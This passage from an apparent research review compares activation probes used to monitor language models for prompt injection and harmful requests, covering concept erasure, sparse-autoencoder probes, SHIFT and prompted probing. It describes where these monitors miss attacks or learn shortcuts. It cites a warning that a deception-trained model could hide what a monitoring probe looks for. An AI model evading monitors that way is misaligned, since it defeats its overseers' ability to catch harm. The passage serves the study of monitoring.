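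Erasure also removes any part of the intended feature that overlaps with the shortcut. If $a$ and $b$ are 60 degrees apart and the noise is equal in all directions, erasing $a$ removes a quarter of $|b|^2$. Fan and colleagues warn that erasure can distort content correlated with the erased concept, and that it doesn't target unlabelled confounders.

Their own tests were on document search and clustering, not probes. In one multilingual search, a text's counterpart in another language came up first for 18% of texts before they erased language and 83% after. They also erased the source from collections that mixed congressional bill summaries, newspaper articles and executive orders, and the clusters then matched the topics better. Erasing the source was safe there because the same topics occurred in each source. In Fomin's collection, where the source often reveals the label, removing dataset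 directions lowered accuracy.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. If commands vary more than questions along some direction, an MLP could still tell the two apart after erasure, even though their average activations are the same. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP could therefore bring the shortcut back.

### Probes on sparse autoencoder components

Most of the evidence suggests that probes do not transfer better when they read the components of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The reason to expect better transfer is that people can interpret many of these components, so a probe on them might rely on meaningful concepts.

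Fomin's SAE probe on Llama-3.1-8B, tested with one dataset left out at a time, had a pooled AUROC of 0.838 and an accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 0.912 and 81.8% for the raw-activation probe. Much of the accuracy gap comes from BIPIA, a large set of attacks embedded in emails, code and tables, where the SAE probe's accuracy was 26.1% and the raw-activation probe's was 63.1%. Without BIPIA, average accuracy is 82.5% for the SAE probe and 85.0% for the raw-activation probe.

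The order reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where the SAE probe scored 76.2% and the raw probe 68.3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the SAE probe was slightly worse overall but caught every attack hidden in InjecAgent's tool outputs, while a raw probe at the same layer caught 28.7%. The better input therefore depends on the model and the kind of attack, so a developer would have to test both inputs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a clearer disadvantage when they limited probes to a few SAE components. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, using HarmBench and Alpaca with some jailbreaks added, and tested them on other datasets with other jailbreaks. They had expected the SAE probes to transfer better than an ordinary linear probe. SAE probes with at least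 five components were nearly perfect on data similar to the training set but did worse on the new datasets than the linear probe, which was nearly perfect on both.

SAEs did help the researchers find shortcuts in the training data. Using the SAE components, they found that HarmBench and Alpaca differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, and they removed these differences before comparing the probes. They point out that this may have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage, because the ordinary probe might otherwise have learned the formatting. The linear probe that transferred well was also trained on the corrected data, and they didn't report how well it would have transferred without the correction.

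Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued in a comment on these results that restricting a probe to a few components is a poor test of interpretability, because training still chooses the components and a small set can include shortcuts. He thinks having a person choose the components would be a fairer test.

### Deleting components by hand

*Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced such a method, called SHIFT:

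1. Train a classifier on the biased data.
2. Find the SAE components inside the language model that contribute most to its accuracy.
3. Have a person look at texts that activate each component and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant components to zero.
5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The training data for the biography task included only male professors and female nurses. The researchers judged 55 of 67 components irrelevant to the task, including one that promoted words associated with women. Deleting those 55 raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. Further training on the biased data then raised it to 89.0%, because little information about gender remained for the classifier to use. A classifier trained on balanced data did only slightly better, at 91.9%.

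The researchers needed no labelled conflict cases, which almost all the remedies in the last few sections require, but they did need components that a person could understand. When they tried the same method with individual neurons, almost none were interpretable. Even deleting 55 neurons chosen with the help of balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of only 41.5%.

Deleting gendered words from the training data works about as well as SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a linear probe trained on layer 1 of the same model after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were removed from the biased training data. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, but accuracy was only 86.5% at layer 4, where the original classifier was. Most of SHIFT's effect also came from components tied to individual words. Deleting only the ten components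 at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined words, gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for deleting only the other 45.

The post attributes the result to the dataset rather than the method, since a shortcut that consists of a few words is too easy a test. Marks says the result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but he still sees a use for it when a developer knows the shortcut and can't collect data that separates it from the intended feature. For example, a model might tell people what they believe instead of what is true, which no list of words would reveal. Another commenter doubts that developers would often be in this position, given how much effort they could put into creating the data.

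SHIFT also has a practical drawback for a monitor, because many of the components it deletes are in earlier layers, and deleting them would change the model's replies. To avoid this, the developer would have to run the text through an edited copy of the model or limit the edits to the layer that the probe reads.

### Asking a question before reading the activations

In prompted probing, the monitoring system adds an instruction to the text, such as a request to say whether it contains violence. The probe then reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, suggest that the instruction makes the model gather the relevant information from earlier tokens in one place.

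The tests used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Linear probes did better with the question than without it, especially with few labelled examples. With enough examples, the probes also did better than the model's own yes-or-no answers, most clearly at detecting wrong answers.

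To test transfer, Tillman and Mossing trained the harassment and violence probes on part of the data, for instance English text only, and tested them on the rest. They made four comparisons between probes that did equally well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary last-token probes in all four comparisons, while SAE probes did worse than the ordinary ones in two. These shifts between training and test data are milder than a change of dataset, because all the passages came from the same expert-labelled collection.

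David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, took the idea to 13 safety benchmarks and asked which part of the instruction matters. They added a short text after the user's message and trained a linear probe on its last token, leaving out one dataset at a time. The additions were an unrelated fact about the ocean, a request to read carefully, a request to classify the input as "A" or "B" with no explanation of the labels, and a request to classify it as malicious or benign. The table gives the average change from adding no text, with recall measured at a 1% false-positive rate:

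| Added text | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Gemma-4-12B | AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | Recall, Llama | Recall, Gemma | Recall, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.001 | +0.013 | +0.001 | — | — | — |
| Read carefully | −0.004 | +0.006 | +0.008 | −9.1 points | +17.3 points | +4.7 points |
| Classify as A or B | +0.036 | +0.027 | +0.012 | −8.4 points | +17.6 points | +4.2 points |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.032 | +0.006 | +19.6 points | +24.2 points | +4.5 points |

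By AUROC, the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification improves the ranking, whatever the criterion. But at the low false-positive rate a monitor needs, naming the real classes helped a lot on Llama and somewhat on Gemma. On HarmBench, it raised the Llama probe's recall from 24.2% to 44.8%, so the probe still missed more than half of the harmful requests.

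The conclusion about asking the model to classify its input is less certain than it looks from the table. On Llama, asking the model to classify the input by its grammar raised AUROC by 0.020, but asking it to classify by length lowered AUROC by 0.016. On Gemma, adding *any* text after the prompt raised the AUROC of a direction learned from some attack datasets and tested on others from 0.74 to about 0.93. Some of the benefit may therefore come just from reading a later token.

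David and Fomin also tried the added texts with probes that combine all the tokens, including attention and MLP probes. On average across their 24 combinations of model, layer and probe, AUROC rose by about 0.012 with the request to classify inputs as malicious or benign and by 0.009 with the fact about the ocean.

The added text can't become a shortcut, because it is the same for every prompt. It can still make an existing shortcut easier for the probe to read, and neither experiment tested the probes on labelled conflict cases. David and Fomin's benchmarks consist of chat-style prompts, so the results may not hold for attacks hidden in long documents or tool outputs.

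Prompted probing takes more compute than ordinary probing, but not necessarily much more. Tillman and Mossing put the whole conversation into a new prompt, which requires another pass through the model. David and Fomin continue from the computation the model has already stored, add 29 tokens, read the probe and discard the addition, so the reply the user sees doesn't change. Tillman and Mossing also warn of a risk that ordinary probes avoid: a model trained in a way that rewards deception could respond to the monitoring question by hiding what the probe is meant to detect.

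### Reading position and fine-tuning

In the 2026 experiment on feature strength, naming the intended feature in an instruction hardly changed the probes, which seems to contradict these results. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have changed how the model represented the passage. But the probe averaged activations over only the passage's tokens, and those activations barely changed.

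Fine-tuning, which updates the language model's own weights, gave a different result. The researchers trained the whole model to answer "X" or "Y" after each passage. Naming a feature in the prompt moved this classifier towards that feature in the large majority of 1,326 cases, and usually did so even when that feature would otherwise have lost. Making the losing feature more intense shifted the fine-tuned classifier by an average of 3.7 points of log-odds, compared with 0.22 for the probe.

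Where the probe reads may explain part of the difference. A language model has to produce the requested category only at the final token, so an instruction can change the activation there while barely changing the activations over the passage. When the question comes after the passage, the passage's activations can't change at all, because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. A probe that averages over the passage alone would then receive the same input with or without the question.

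The feature-strength experiment offers some support for this. Its researchers also trained probes at the final token, where the model was about to answer. In three other models, the feature rankings from these probes correlated with those from fine-tuning at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for probes that read an average over the passage. So a probe that reads the final token behaves more like a fine-tuned model, even though the weights of the model it reads stay fixed.

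Nobody has shown that naming the intended feature makes a final-token probe rely on it rather than on a shortcut. David and Fomin's results with the labels A and B suggest that the name matters little for ranking, but maliciousness may be a special case because models have had extensive safety training and may represent it whenever they have to classify something. To test this directly, one could train separate final-token probes on harmful commands and benign questions, using prompts with a question about harmfulness, a question about grammar, or the labels A and B. The probes could then be compared on benign commands and harmful questions.

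Fine-tuning a separate monitor would let the developer use the already observed effect of naming a feature, but would require running another model. Tillman and Mossing didn't compare the two approaches directly, but mention that a much smaller fine-tuned model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best moderation probes. When no feature was named, however, fine-tuned classifiers still followed the stronger of two features, and lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest for them too. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the training runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.
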